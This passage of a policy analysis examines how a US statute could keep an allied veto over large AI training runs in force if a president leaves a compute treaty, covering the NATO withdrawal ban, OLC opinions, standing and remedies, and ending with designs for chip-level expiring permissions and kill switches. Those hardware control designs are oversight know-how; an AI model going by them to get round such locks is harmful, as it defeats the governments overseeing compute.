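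The provision also bars officials from spending federal money, directly or indirectly, to support a decision to leave. Congress had earlier tried a funding bar alone, in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. According to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023), Trump's signing statement that year addressed the NATO bar and the Open Skies notice rule in similar language. Sending a diplomatic note costs almost nothing, so the funding bar matters mainly for related work, such as planning the exit and closing offices.

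Before acting, the president must consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and notify them in writing at least 180 days ahead. The duty covers "any deliberation or decision", so Congress should hear about a withdrawal while officials are still discussing it. NATO's exit clause requires another year's notice to the other members, bringing the total to nearly 18 months. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* summarises a July 2026 discussion among scholars, former government lawyers, litigators and congressional staff. Several doubted that the executive branch would treat the 180-day requirement as binding, since it had ignored the similar rule for Open Skies.

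An earlier version, which the Senate passed, had a fourth part that would have let either house adopt a resolution authorising its lawyers to challenge an unlawful withdrawal in court. Negotiators from the two houses removed it. The participants at Brookings recalled some unease about committing Congress to lawsuits decades ahead, but the decisive reason was that the sponsors would otherwise have lost the whole provision. Congress therefore passed a ban without saying who could enforce it, which makes it harder to find someone with standing to sue.

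A president can also undermine NATO without leaving it. One participant reported that European officials worry less about formal withdrawal than about Washington leaving key posts empty, blocking exercises or obstructing a response to Russia. The ban on withdrawal does little to prevent this, because the North Atlantic Treaty requires few specific actions from the US. An allied veto would be easier to protect because it forbids particular uses of particular machines, so Congress can make violating it illegal.

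### OLC's claim that only the president decides

The executive branch already has a legal argument against such a ban. In *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* (April 2020), Anderson and Vaddi warned that Trump might not feel bound by Congress's limits on leaving the treaty. The next month the White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) about the 120-day notice rule, and OLC advised that it was unconstitutional. OLC set out its reasoning that September in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty*.

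OLC first asked whom the rule restrained. The text told the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress, and OLC considered reading it as requiring them only to do their best with whatever the president told them. It rejected that reading because a president must see that subordinates obey the law, so the rule in effect stopped the president from giving notice for 120 days. This reasoning seems right, and it means Congress cannot avoid the constitutional dispute by addressing a ban to cabinet members.

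OLC then based the president's claim on the executive power, command of the armed forces, and a role in making treaties and in appointing and receiving ambassadors. It concluded that together these powers make the president solely responsible for diplomacy and for carrying out treaties. But the president shares the powers to make treaties and appoint ambassadors with the Senate.

Next, OLC repeated the argument from its NAFTA opinion that using an exit clause is part of carrying out a treaty, so the president decides whether and when to leave. One answer is Judge Gasch's distinction in the Taiwan case between speaking for the country and deciding for it. The Congressional Research Service describes another answer, which is that if leaving a treaty is part of executing the law, a statute restricting withdrawal is also a law the president must execute.

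So far, the argument would show only that a president may leave when Congress has said nothing. To defeat a statute, OLC also had to show that only the president may decide. It relied on a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, which held that only the president can recognise foreign governments because the country must speak with one voice. OLC saw the same need when the US leaves a treaty. But if a statute banned withdrawal without Congress's consent, the country would still speak with one voice, because the US would remain a member until the president and Congress agreed to leave.

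OLC also argued that none of Congress's own powers supported the notice rule, because the rule did not regulate war, trade or immigration or change the treaty's effect inside the US, and only governed how the executive dealt with other governments. That fairly describes a rule about giving notice before leaving a treaty on surveillance flights. The argument applies less well to the NATO ban, because NATO membership affects when American forces might have to fight, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund those forces.

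Finally, OLC turned to history. It knew of no earlier law that had blocked or delayed a withdrawal and, like the appeals court in 1979, of no treaty that had stayed in force over a president's opposition. It cited President Hayes, who in 1879 vetoed a bill ordering him to end parts of a treaty with China, and President Wilson, who refused to carry out a similar order in a 1920 shipping law. But Hayes and Wilson were resisting orders to leave treaties, not to stay in them. The lack of precedent also hurts both sides, because Congress had never forbidden a withdrawal and so no president had won a dispute over such a ban.

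The Congressional Research Service found no public claim before 2020 that the power to withdraw from treaties belonged to the president alone, but the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) quoted internal memoranda that made the claim in 1979 and 1988. The 1979 memorandum concerned SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Some senators wanted to consent only on the condition that later presidents get the Senate's approval before withdrawing. OLC objected that the exit clause used the supreme-interests test, and that only the president could judge whether it was met. In its view, neither a Senate condition nor a statute could change that. The Senate never approved SALT II, so the point was never tested. Leaving a supreme-interests test out of a compute treaty would deprive a president of this argument.

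### What a statute changes in court

A court that agreed to hear the dispute would probably start with *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel-mills case, which President Truman lost. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case set out what has become the standard test for disputes between a president and Congress. The test sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about them.

| What Congress has done | The president's position | Example |
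|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | Reagan ends the air agreement with South Africa, as a 1986 law required |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain | Bush leaves the ABM Treaty |
| Forbidden it | Weakest | A president leaves NATO without Congress |

In the weakest category, a president can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone, so that Congress cannot legislate on the subject. Jackson wrote that courts should examine such claims with caution, because they threaten the balance between the branches. A statute forbidding withdrawal therefore makes the president's best evidence, a century of unilateral exits, much less useful. Those exits may show that presidents can leave treaties when Congress is silent, but they are little evidence that presidents can do so when Congress has forbidden it.

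*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* is the president's best precedent. A statute let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to apply it, because presidents had long taken no position on who had sovereignty over the city. The Supreme Court sided with the president. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. The Constitution does not mention a power to recognise governments, so the case shows that a presidential power can be both unwritten and exclusive. The Court also gave little weight to occasions when presidents had cooperated with Congress, which weakens the argument based on 19th-century treaty withdrawals that the two branches made together.

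But the justices declined to endorse a broader claim that the president has exclusive authority over diplomacy, and wrote that a president is "not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" in foreign affairs. Leaving a treaty is also harder to separate from Congress's work than recognising a government, because the Constitution gives the Senate an explicit role in making treaties.

*Trump v. United States*, the 2024 decision on prosecuting former presidents, also helps the president. The Supreme Court held that Congress cannot regulate, and courts cannot examine, how a president uses powers that are exclusively presidential. It counted removing executive officers among those powers, which would help government lawyers revive the comparison between dismissing officials and leaving treaties. Their opponents would reply that the Court named several other exclusive powers, including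 pardoning and recognizing foreign countries, but did not name leaving treaties.

The president lost *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case over tariffs, in February 2026. One participant at Brookings suggested using the decision to defend agreements on subjects that the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as trade and defence. The decision also called a 1981 precedent "exceedingly narrow". In that earlier case, the Court had let a president settle claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated the practice. The narrow reading makes it harder to infer a large presidential power from Congress's silence. Still, the government could distinguish the tariff case quite easily, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to tax imports but not the power to leave treaties.

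President Biden's conduct slightly strengthens Congress's case. When he signed the 2023 defence act, he objected to several other sections but not to the NATO ban, and the Brookings participants said his administration had debated the question before staying silent. OLC would answer that one president's silence cannot give up a power that belongs to the presidency.

Congress seems to have the better argument, mainly because OLC has to stretch a ruling about recognition to cover treaties. The Congressional Research Service, however, finds no clear answer in the precedents. The participants at Brookings called OLC's position untenable, but they had met to plan a challenge to withdrawal, so their agreement is weak evidence of what judges would do.

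### The ban after the threats of 2026

In 2026, Trump threatened to leave NATO but did not follow through. On 1 April he told reporters he was "absolutely" considering it, and expressed disgust that the allies had not helped the US reopen the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), many people expected him to announce a withdrawal in a televised address that evening, but he did not.

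Some members of Congress think the 2023 law needs strengthening. In March 2025, Representative Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and a Republican colleague introduced a bill against withdrawal, *H.R. 2010* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). On 24 September 2026, Panetta and Joe Wilson, another Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act. Raufoglu (2026) explains in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* that a president would have to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and report on the legal basis, strategic reasons and likely consequences. Any step towards withdrawal would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would also bar funds and speed up votes in Congress and court review.

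The bill treats withdrawal as a decision about war, which addresses OLC's objection that the Open Skies rule was not based on any power of Congress. Its 30-day limit suits NATO because the treaty keeps the US in for a year after notice anyway. The same limit would be dangerous in a compute statute, since a president might need only 30 days of unrestricted use of the compute.

Senior officials told Raufoglu that there were "no plans" to abandon the allies, though the US might reconsider its relations with members that refused it bases or airspace. On 25 November Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Mar-a-Lago, and NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) called the meeting outstanding. The 2023 ban therefore remains in force and untested. Nobody outside the administration can tell whether it restrained Trump or he was using the threat to bargain.

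### The conditions on leaving the World Health Organization

A much older law shows what can happen when a president leaves without meeting Congress's conditions. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no exit clause. When Congress authorised the US to join in 1948, it reserved a right for the US to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid in full what it owed the organisation for the current fiscal year.

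Trump ordered the US to leave the WHO in January 2025, and his administration went ahead with the withdrawal a year later. According to the participants at Brookings, the WHO maintains that the US has not validly left because it has not paid its outstanding dues. The payment condition gave the WHO a legal argument and may make it easier for a later president to return by declaring that the US never left, but it did not make the administration pay or keep taking part.

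This dispute is a poor guide to how a court would treat the NATO ban, because the 1948 law let the president leave once the conditions were met. More importantly for a compute agreement, if allies and the US government disagreed about whether the US was still bound, American companies would have to choose whom to believe, and the disagreement would not stop a training run already under way. The treaty should also name an ally to receive notices of withdrawal. NATO members send theirs to the US government, so the US would in effect be notifying itself if it withdrew.

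### Putting the veto into American law

Congress could avoid much of this dispute by requiring allied consent in domestic law. Such a statute might forbid anyone in the US to train or run certain AI systems above a set amount of compute without written consent from a set number of named governments. Withdrawing from the treaty would end the promise to the allies, but training or running these systems without consent would still be illegal.

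OLC's 2020 opinion leaves room for this. OLC objected to the Open Skies rule because it controlled what the executive told other governments, but accepted that Congress can create domestic obligations that add to a treaty or even conflict with it. A ban on certain training runs would regulate companies and machines inside the US rather than diplomacy. It would also rest on Congress's power over commerce, which is much better established than any power it has over treaty withdrawal.

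A president cannot repeal a statute by leaving a related treaty. The Congressional Research Service expects that all existing laws about NATO would remain in force after a withdrawal, including those on arms exports, military purchasing and visas for NATO staff. But some would be hard to apply because they depend on a relationship that would have ended. A compute statute would also be hard to apply if it only required companies to obey "the agreement" or referred decisions to a board on which the US no longer sat. The statute should instead define the forbidden uses itself, name the governments whose consent counts and set out how they give it after the US withdraws.

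Congress has used a statute to preserve part of a relationship before. After President Carter decided to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for the US to supply Taiwan with enough arms to defend itself. Carter no longer wanted the treaty but was willing to sign a substitute. A president trying to escape an allied veto over compute would refuse to sign one, so Congress has to pass the domestic rule when it approves the treaty.

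To repeal the statute, a president would need a majority in each house, so the veto's supporters could block repeal by holding a majority in either one. They would have to watch large bills closely, because Kaine and Rubio passed their ban as part of the annual defence act, and a president's supporters in Congress could put a repeal in the same kind of bill. Giving foreign governments authority over conduct inside the US also raises constitutional doubts, which a drafter could reduce by having a federal agency issue the licence after the allied governments consent.

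#### Who could refuse an order

The domestic statute would matter most to the people a president needs to carry out a forbidden run. If a president ordered a company to start one, the company's lawyers could point out that the statute made the run illegal whether or not the treaty still existed. Engineers could refuse for the same reason, and so could AI systems trained to follow the law.

Government officials would be in a weaker position than companies, because OLC's opinions bind only officials. A president could obtain an OLC opinion that the statute was unconstitutional and tell officials to ignore the statute. The president might then seize the data centres, as Truman seized the steel mills. *Youngstown* would be a strong precedent against that seizure, especially if Congress had considered and forbidden it. The government's best reply would be that military AI falls under the president's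 command of the armed forces. The case for the statute is therefore stronger for commercial data centres than for the Pentagon's own.

#### The president as enforcer

The Justice Department would normally enforce the statute, and it answers to the president whom the statute restrains. A recent law on TikTok shows how easily enforcement can fail. From January 2025, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores in February, after the attorney general assured them they would not be liable.

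A president could give AI companies the same assurance and promise to pardon anyone who faced criminal charges. Heavy criminal penalties would therefore deter less than they seem to. Companies would have more to fear from private claims for damages, which a pardon cannot cancel, and from civil penalties that the next administration could still collect. These threats work only if executives expect another administration to follow. If they believed that the president was about to take power permanently, obeying might be their safest course.

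### Clauses for a compute statute

A statute built to outlast the treaty would need at least the following clauses:

1. A ban on specified uses of compute without allied consent. It should cover federal agencies, contractors and companies, and define the uses without relying on the treaty's text.
2. A statement that the ban continues if the US suspends, leaves or breaks the treaty, with a procedure for consent that does not need American participation.
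3. A ban on suspending or leaving the treaty without an act of Congress.
4. A bar on spending federal money on either a forbidden use or an unauthorised exit, including money for chips, electricity and staff.
5. A duty on the president to tell Congress when officials start considering an exit, and a duty on companies to report any order to carry out a forbidden use.
6. A rule that no emergency law overrides the ban. In the tariff case, Trump had relied on an emergency-powers law that does not mention tariffs, and a president might look for authority over data centres in similarly general wording.
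7. Protection from dismissal, loss of contracts and prosecution for people and companies that refuse an unlawful order.
8. Civil liability with a limitation period of perhaps ten years, and a rule that neither a presidential order nor a government promise not to enforce the law is a defence.
9. Authority for either house to sue, which the NATO ban lost in negotiation.
10. A severability clause, under which the rest of the statute survives if a court strikes down one part.

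The severability clause matters because the ban on leaving the treaty is the part of the statute most vulnerable to OLC's argument. If a court accepted that argument, the president could withdraw, but the ban on using the compute would remain in force.

A president may need to act faster than the allies can vote, for instance to defend against an AI-enabled attack. One participant at Brookings proposed that the NATO law treat suspension separately from withdrawal, so that a president could respond lawfully to a real emergency. Copying that into a compute statute would reopen suspension as the quickest way around the veto. A safer exception would list a few defensive uses in advance, cap the compute available for them and expire after a few days unless Congress extended it.

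Congress might pass only some of these clauses, as it did with NATO. If sponsors had to choose, they should keep the ban on use rather than the ban on leaving, because the ban on use would still bind a president who left the treaty. With only a ban on leaving, a president could stay in the treaty and still break a promise that had no force in domestic law.

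## Getting a court to stop an unlawful withdrawal

If Congress forbids withdrawal from a compute agreement and the president gives notice anyway, the ban helps only if someone can get a court to enforce it. No US court order against a treaty withdrawal has survived appeal. Since Goldwater v. Carter in 1979, judges have dismissed such challenges without deciding whether the president had the power to withdraw.

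Courts often dismiss lawsuits between branches of government without ruling on the merits. Payvand Ahdout, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has compiled every case in which one branch of the federal government sued another. Legal Theory Blog's *Ahdout on Interbranch Litigation* (2026) reports that the courts have developed rules on standing, timing and restraint that together make a ruling on the merits difficult to get. Ahdout argues that these dismissals are not neutral, which is plainly true of treaty withdrawal, because a dismissal lets the president leave the treaty.

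### Whether a court would hear the case

Four justices in *Goldwater* relied on the political question doctrine, which leaves some disputes to the president and Congress. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed six signs of such a dispute. The two most important are that the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch and that judges have no workable legal standard for deciding it. Another is the risk of embarrassment if the branches give foreign governments different answers.

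In *Kucinich v. Bush*, the 2002 case about the ABM Treaty, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on several of these signs. Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 colleagues had sued just before the treaty ended, without asking for emergency relief. Bates accepted that *Goldwater* did not bind him, because no single line of reasoning had won a majority, but he found Justice Rehnquist's opinion persuasive. He also thought Russia might already have acted on the American notice, so reversing it a year later would embarrass the United States.

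The law became more favourable to challengers ten years later, with *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). The lower courts had refused to rule on the passport dispute over Jerusalem because they thought they would have to decide the city's political status. The Supreme Court held that they only had to decide whether a statute gave an American citizen a right and whether that statute was constitutional, as courts routinely do. Even if the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognise governments, it does not let the president decide which statutes are valid.

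A statute against withdrawal would let challengers make the same argument. It would also answer Justice Powell's objection in Goldwater that Congress had not yet confronted the president. Challengers could still lose after a court agreed to rule, as Zivotofsky did. He won the right to a ruling in 2012 but lost the case in 2015.

Lawyers disagree about how far the 2012 decision reaches. The Congressional Research Service cites Ganesh Sitaraman and Ingrid Wuerth, who think it lowered the barriers to foreign affairs cases generally, and Curtis Bradley, who thinks it was unusual because the executive was disregarding a clear statute. Justice Sotomayor warned at the time that some disputes over a statute's validity might still be political questions. Even Bradley's narrower reading would cover a compute agreement protected by a clear statute. An agreement without one, such as the UN climate convention,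 would be much harder to defend in court. Michael Gerrard, who directs a climate law centre at Columbia University, said in E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty* that courts might refuse to hear even a later dispute over rejoining, either as a political question or for lack of standing.

The current Supreme Court seems fairly willing to settle disputes between the branches. Beske (2022) cites *Trump v. Mazars*, in which the Court set rules for congressional subpoenas of a president's financial records even though it acknowledged that the branches had settled such fights themselves for two centuries.

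Drafters can help by giving judges questions they can answer. A court would probably decline to rule on whether a rival's AI progress had jeopardised the supreme interests of the US. It would have much less reason to decline to rule on whether both houses had voted for withdrawal, or whether a company had trained a model above a stated size without the required consent.

### Which legislators could sue

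A plaintiff also needs standing, and the defendant must have caused an injury that is particular to that plaintiff.

Individual legislators will usually fail this test. In 1996 Congress passed the Line Item Veto Act, which let presidents cancel individual items of spending after signing them into law. Six members who had voted against the act sued. It allowed any member of Congress to sue, but the Supreme Court still dismissed the case in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). The six had lost political power that they shared equally with every other member, not something that belonged to them personally, and Congress cannot by statute give standing to people who would otherwise lack it. A year later, the Court struck down the same act in a case brought by New York City and other plaintiffs with money at stake.

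Judge Bates applied Raines to the ABM plaintiffs. The House had not authorised their suit, and had voted 254 to 169 to block Kucinich's attempt to get a resolution considered. Bates added that Congress had other remedies, such as refusing to fund missile defences, banning their deployment or impeaching the president. The plaintiffs decided not to appeal, according to the Arms Control Association (2003). Bates's point about other remedies was reasonable when the president still needed years of money from Congress to build interceptors, but it is much weaker when the chips are already installed and a private company is paying for the electricity.

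#### A whole chamber

Courts take a suit more seriously when a whole chamber has authorised it. Participants in the July 2026 Brookings session thought a suit authorised by both houses would have the strongest claim to standing, though Congress has apparently never tried one. A single house could authorise its own suit by simple resolution, even though the NATO law lost its clause on lawsuits.

The most useful precedent for one house of Congress suing alone is *House of Representatives v. Mnuchin*, a dispute over President Trump's border wall. The D.C. Circuit held that the House could sue when the executive spent money that Congress had not appropriated. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the dispute had ended, so it is persuasive rather than binding. A bar on spending federal money on a forbidden training run would let a house make the same argument, but only if the run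 used federal money. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) also cautions that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review.

Without a spending claim, a chamber of Congress may be unable to sue on the strongest part of its case against withdrawal, the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation* explains that legislators generally cannot sue merely because the executive is misapplying a statute. One participant at Brookings suggested that the chamber should claim to be defending the Constitution's division of power and use the statute as proof that the president was acting against Congress. This is sensible, but no court has accepted it in a treaty case.

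The House should also hold a full vote on whether to sue. It has sometimes let five of its leaders, known as the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, decide on its behalf. Miller Gootnick (2021) describes three lawsuits that the group started by party-line votes of three to two, and the executive's argument that the House cannot delegate the decision.

#### Thirty-four senators

A bolder theory would let 34 senators sue as individuals. Under this theory, 34 senators can block withdrawal from an Article II treaty because 34 of 100 can stop the US from joining one, so a president who withdraws without a vote nullifies their votes.

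The precedent for letting legislators sue is *Coleman v. Miller* (1939). Twenty Kansas state senators voted against ratifying a constitutional amendment, which would have failed on a tie if the lieutenant governor had not broken it. The Supreme Court let the senators sue because their votes had been nullified, but it later read that decision very narrowly in *Raines v. Byrd*.

The NATO law creates a further difficulty because it lets ordinary majorities of both houses approve an exit. The 34 senators would have to argue that this part of the law was unconstitutional, attacking the statute everyone else was relying on. A compute treaty could avoid this conflict if the Senate consented on the condition that two thirds of its members approve any withdrawal. The Senate should then hold a vote when a president threatens to leave, so that the 34 have votes they actually cast to defend. But the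 theory would not help with a congressional-executive agreement, which never needed two thirds.

### Companies and workers as plaintiffs

Private plaintiffs have an advantage because they can lose money or a job. For a NATO case, the participants at Brookings preferred three groups of plaintiffs. The first is the Americans, possibly fewer than 100, who work directly for the alliance in jobs that require citizenship of a member country, though NATO could remove their injury by letting them keep those jobs. The second is Virginia, which could sue over contracts that Old Dominion University and the city of Norfolk appear to have with a NATO command. The third is defence companies with direct NATO contracts, which have an obvious financial injury but little desire to sue an administration that is also their customer. Smaller technology firms funded by NATO's innovation programme might be more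 willing to sue, since they could lose a larger share of their revenue.

An agreement on compute would affect more businesses, and the possible plaintiffs are easier to find.

| Plaintiff | Possible injury | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or data centre operator | The government takes over its machines or orders it to run a forbidden job | It may prefer to obey and keep its government contracts |
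| Cloud customer | It loses computing time that it has reserved | The loss may begin only when the forbidden run does |
| Allied contractor | Its supply or maintenance contract ends when the US leaves | It may depend on other American customers |
| American employee of the project | The job requires citizenship of a member country | The project could keep the employee on |
| Part-owner of the chips | It loses control of its property | A court may award money instead |

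The operator has the best legal claim but the least incentive to sue, because an AI company might make a fortune from the run that the allies had vetoed. Steel companies had standing against President Truman because he had seized their mills, and they had reason to sue because they wanted the mills back.

A cloud customer is more likely to object, but has to sue over the event that caused its loss. Suppose a drug company has reserved a tenth of a data centre and loses it to the president's training run. A ruling that the US was still in the treaty might not get the capacity back, so the company should ask the court to stop the run under the domestic statute and challenge the withdrawal in the same case.

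#### Creating injuries in advance

Contracts can make the injury occur on the day a president gives notice of withdrawal. The project could promise customers a discount on computing time that lasted while the US was a member and ended when a president gave notice. An allied maintenance company's contract could require it to start dismissing staff on the same day. American universities could receive yearly grants on similar terms. These losses have to be real, because judges would be suspicious of a token payment included only to produce a lawsuit. Universities, small companies and state governments are more likely to sue than a handful of AI companies that depend on federal goodwill.

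Forbidden uses should stay forbidden after withdrawal, but it could help to make other benefits depend on membership, because if every right survived withdrawal unchanged, nobody could show that the withdrawal had caused an injury.

Congress can create individual rights too. The Congressional Research Service suggests that people affected by a NATO withdrawal might base a claim on the other NATO laws that would remain in force. A compute statute could go further and let customers sue over lost capacity and employees over lost jobs. Letting every citizen sue would not work, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that plaintiffs must show concrete harm even when a statute has been violated.

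Rights to information have proved easier to enforce. In March 2026 the legal publication Lawfare sued the State Department for failing to publish international agreements as the law requires. On 31 August the court largely denied the government's motion to dismiss. A compute statute could likewise require the government to publish any notice of withdrawal, the legal opinion behind it and a record of very large training runs. A newspaper could then sue for any documents the government withheld. Such a suit would not stop a training run, but it might give a better-placed plaintiff time to act.

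### What to ask for and when to sue

Suing the president by name would invite a long argument over whether a court can give a president orders. The Supreme Court might take up only that question and never rule on the withdrawal. The participants at Brookings would therefore sue the State Department officials who handle NATO withdrawal notices. If a compute treaty has an ally handle those notices instead, plaintiffs would have to sue the secretary of state who signs the notice or the officials who carry it out.

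The group at Brookings also preferred a declaratory judgment, in which a court states the legal position without ordering anyone to do anything. The court would declare that the notice was insufficient and the US was still a member. Campbell (2017), a law professor who as a member of Congress sued President Clinton over the war in Yugoslavia, also recommends declaratory judgments, because it is difficult to write an injunction against an executive that refuses to act.

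A declaration suits a NATO case, where the dispute is mostly about membership, but in a compute case it could leave a forbidden training run going. Plaintiffs should also ask for an injunction against the company running the data centre. Such an order avoids the problem of commanding a president, and it can bar the company from running a specific job on specific machines without written consent from named governments.

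Timing is harder to get right. If plaintiffs sue before the president gives notice, a court may find the case premature. If they wait until the notice period ends, it may find that it is too late to act. For NATO, the group thought the year after notice was probably the only safe time to sue, though some members argued that an unlawful notice never starts the clock. Relying on that argument to protect a compute veto would be risky, because the president will treat the year as starting with the notice.

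The facts of a withdrawal are rarely in dispute, so both sides could ask for judgment without a trial. The participants at Brookings also warned that the Trump administration now quickly seeks emergency relief from the Supreme Court when it loses, and that plaintiffs may get only one chance to present a fully argued case. They wanted the case to be urgent enough for judges to take it seriously, but not so urgent that the Supreme Court would dispose of it in a brief order, as it did in Goldwater.

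### Courts abroad that stopped an exit

Governments obeyed both of the foreign rulings that Harold Koh cites for the mirror principle. The UK Supreme Court decided *Miller*, the Brexit case, by eight votes to three in January 2017, before ministers had given notice of withdrawal. Parliament then passed an act allowing ministers to give notice, and they did so in March.

The British constitution lets ministers make and leave most treaties without Parliament's approval, so the judges did not find a general rule against ministers withdrawing on their own. The case depended on the rights that a 1972 act had brought into British law, because ministers cannot use their treaty powers to change domestic law. The claimants could also get into court more easily, because English law requires only a sufficient interest in the matter.

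In October 2016, South Africa gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. The following February, the High Court in Pretoria ordered the government to revoke the notice. The constitution requires Parliament to approve most treaties before they bind the country, and the judges inferred that leaving needed Parliament's approval too.

American judges could draw the same inference from the Senate's role in making treaties, but the D.C. Circuit declined to in 1979. South Africa's constitution differs in ways that helped the challengers there. It was twenty years old, so the government could not cite a century of accepted withdrawals. It lets people sue in the public interest to protect constitutional rights, and an opposition party brought the case. It also requires courts to declare unconstitutional conduct invalid, which leaves less room for a political question doctrine.

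Miller is the more useful model for a compute agreement because drafters can copy the feature that decided the case. If Congress gives Americans rights that depend on membership in the agreement, their lawyers can argue that a president who withdraws is repealing part of a statute. US courts don't have to follow British reasoning, but it is well established in American law that a president can't repeal a statute without Congress.

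### When the judgment counts abroad

An American court can decide whether the president broke American law, but international law determines whether the US has left the treaty. That depends mainly on who signed the withdrawal notice. According to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, Article 67 of the Vienna Convention requires the signature of someone entitled to represent the state, such as the president or the secretary of state. Other governments do not normally have to ask whether Congress approved.

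Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state can treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if giving it broke a domestic rule of fundamental importance about the power to make treaties, and the violation was manifest, meaning obvious to any other state acting in good faith. The article is about joining a treaty, so using it to cancel an exit requires an analogy. The participants at Brookings thought NATO's council might try this argument. They called the test very demanding, but thought a US judgment against the withdrawal would make the case about as strong as possible.

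In 2002, the International Court of Justice made the Article 46 test harder to meet in a boundary case between Cameroon and Nigeria. It held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has properly publicised it, and that governments have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional arrangements. The US should therefore formally notify its partners of the limit on the president's authority when it joins. If the treaty requires a withdrawal notice to include a certified vote of Congress, there is no need to rely on Article 46.

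Violating an American statute has not been enough on its own to stop a withdrawal. The administration ignored the 120-day notice law when it left the Open Skies Treaty, yet Canada, which keeps the treaty's official records, still lists the US as having left. No court had ruled against the exit, and Congress took no formal action afterwards.

A judgment could also help a later president. The group at Brookings advised a successor to declare that the US had never left, because talk of rejoining would concede that the exit was valid. Indonesia is a loose precedent. It announced its withdrawal from the United Nations in 1965 and took its seat again the next year without applying for membership. Unlike Indonesia's absence, though, a US withdrawal could lead to a more powerful AI, which returning to the treaty would not undo.

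### How a win can fail

#### The ruling comes too late

Menachem Zivotofsky, the boy in the passport case, was born in October 2002 and was twelve when the Supreme Court ruled on the merits. In its 2012 decision, the Court had sent the case back to the lower courts because they had considered only whether they could hear it.

Courts can move much faster. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 required them to expedite challenges, and the Supreme Court decided Raines 175 days after the plaintiffs sued. It ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after the seizure. A compute statute could copy the 1996 act's expedited appeals, but even a case decided as quickly as Raines would end only about a week before a six-month notice period expired. If the president instead suspended the veto on the first day, the forbidden use might be complete within 55 days. Plaintiffs would need a temporary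 order within hours or days, and the statute should direct courts to keep the veto in force while the case continues.

#### The president ignores the order

Judges depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders. The US Marshals, who would make an arrest for contempt, are part of the Justice Department, and a president can pardon criminal contempt. In April 2025 a federal judge found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt over deportation flights to El Salvador, and appeals were still holding up the proceedings months later.

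An order against a company is more likely to work. A judge can impose civil fines that grow every day, and a bank holding the company's money has its own reasons to obey the court. Employees who ignored the order would also know that they were defying a named judge, not just taking a side in a constitutional argument. But if the president has put soldiers in the data centre, fines will not be enough to get the machines switched off.

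#### The president stays in and stops cooperating

After losing in court, a president could keep the US in the agreement but make it useless, as European officials fear with NATO. For a compute agreement, the president might leave the American seat empty, refuse visas to allied inspectors or stop paying for the monitoring equipment.

A judge can't easily order a government to cooperate in good faith, but can order it to issue a visa within ten days or hand over last month's usage records. Drafters should write the duties as specific acts like these. They should also provide that a missing vote or a failed inspection counts as a refusal of consent, so that the bans on certain uses still apply when the American seat is empty.

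## Building a veto that still works after withdrawal

Withdrawing from a treaty ends a country's legal commitment but does not change the hardware. If American data centres need allied consent to keep running when the US withdraws, they will still need it the next day. By then the treaty has served its main purpose, which was to get the locks installed and give allies the keys.

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), one of the most important advantages of building rules into chips is that no state can suddenly abandon them. Once several states have signed a set of rules and loaded it onto the chips, no state can rewrite it alone.

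Allied governments may spend the first days after a withdrawal arguing about how to respond, so a drafter needs to know what each kind of lock does if nobody acts.

| Mechanism | If the allies do nothing | If the allies refuse consent |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permission | The chips run until the current permission ends, then stop | The same |
| Signatures from several governments | No new run can start, but an approved run continues until its approval expires | The same |
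| Split model weights | Stored models stay locked, but copies already unlocked keep running | The same |
| Kill switch | The machines keep running | The machines stop, if the signal reaches them |
| Data centre on allied soil | The machines keep serving everyone who has access, including the US government | The host government cuts off American users or closes the site |

Expiring permissions, joint signatures and split weights let the allies exercise their veto without acting, so a president gains nothing by moving faster than eight governments can agree. By contrast, a kill switch or a data centre abroad protects the allies only if someone gives an order in time.

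### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission lets a chip run for a fixed time, after which whoever holds the keys must renew it. The most detailed public design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works in four steps:

1. A small circuit in the chip generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The key holder signs that number with a private key and sends the signature back.
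3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into the chip. If it is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip that it controls.

The random number changes every time, so nobody can reuse an old permission. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a restart needs fresh consent. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits in each chip and calculates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

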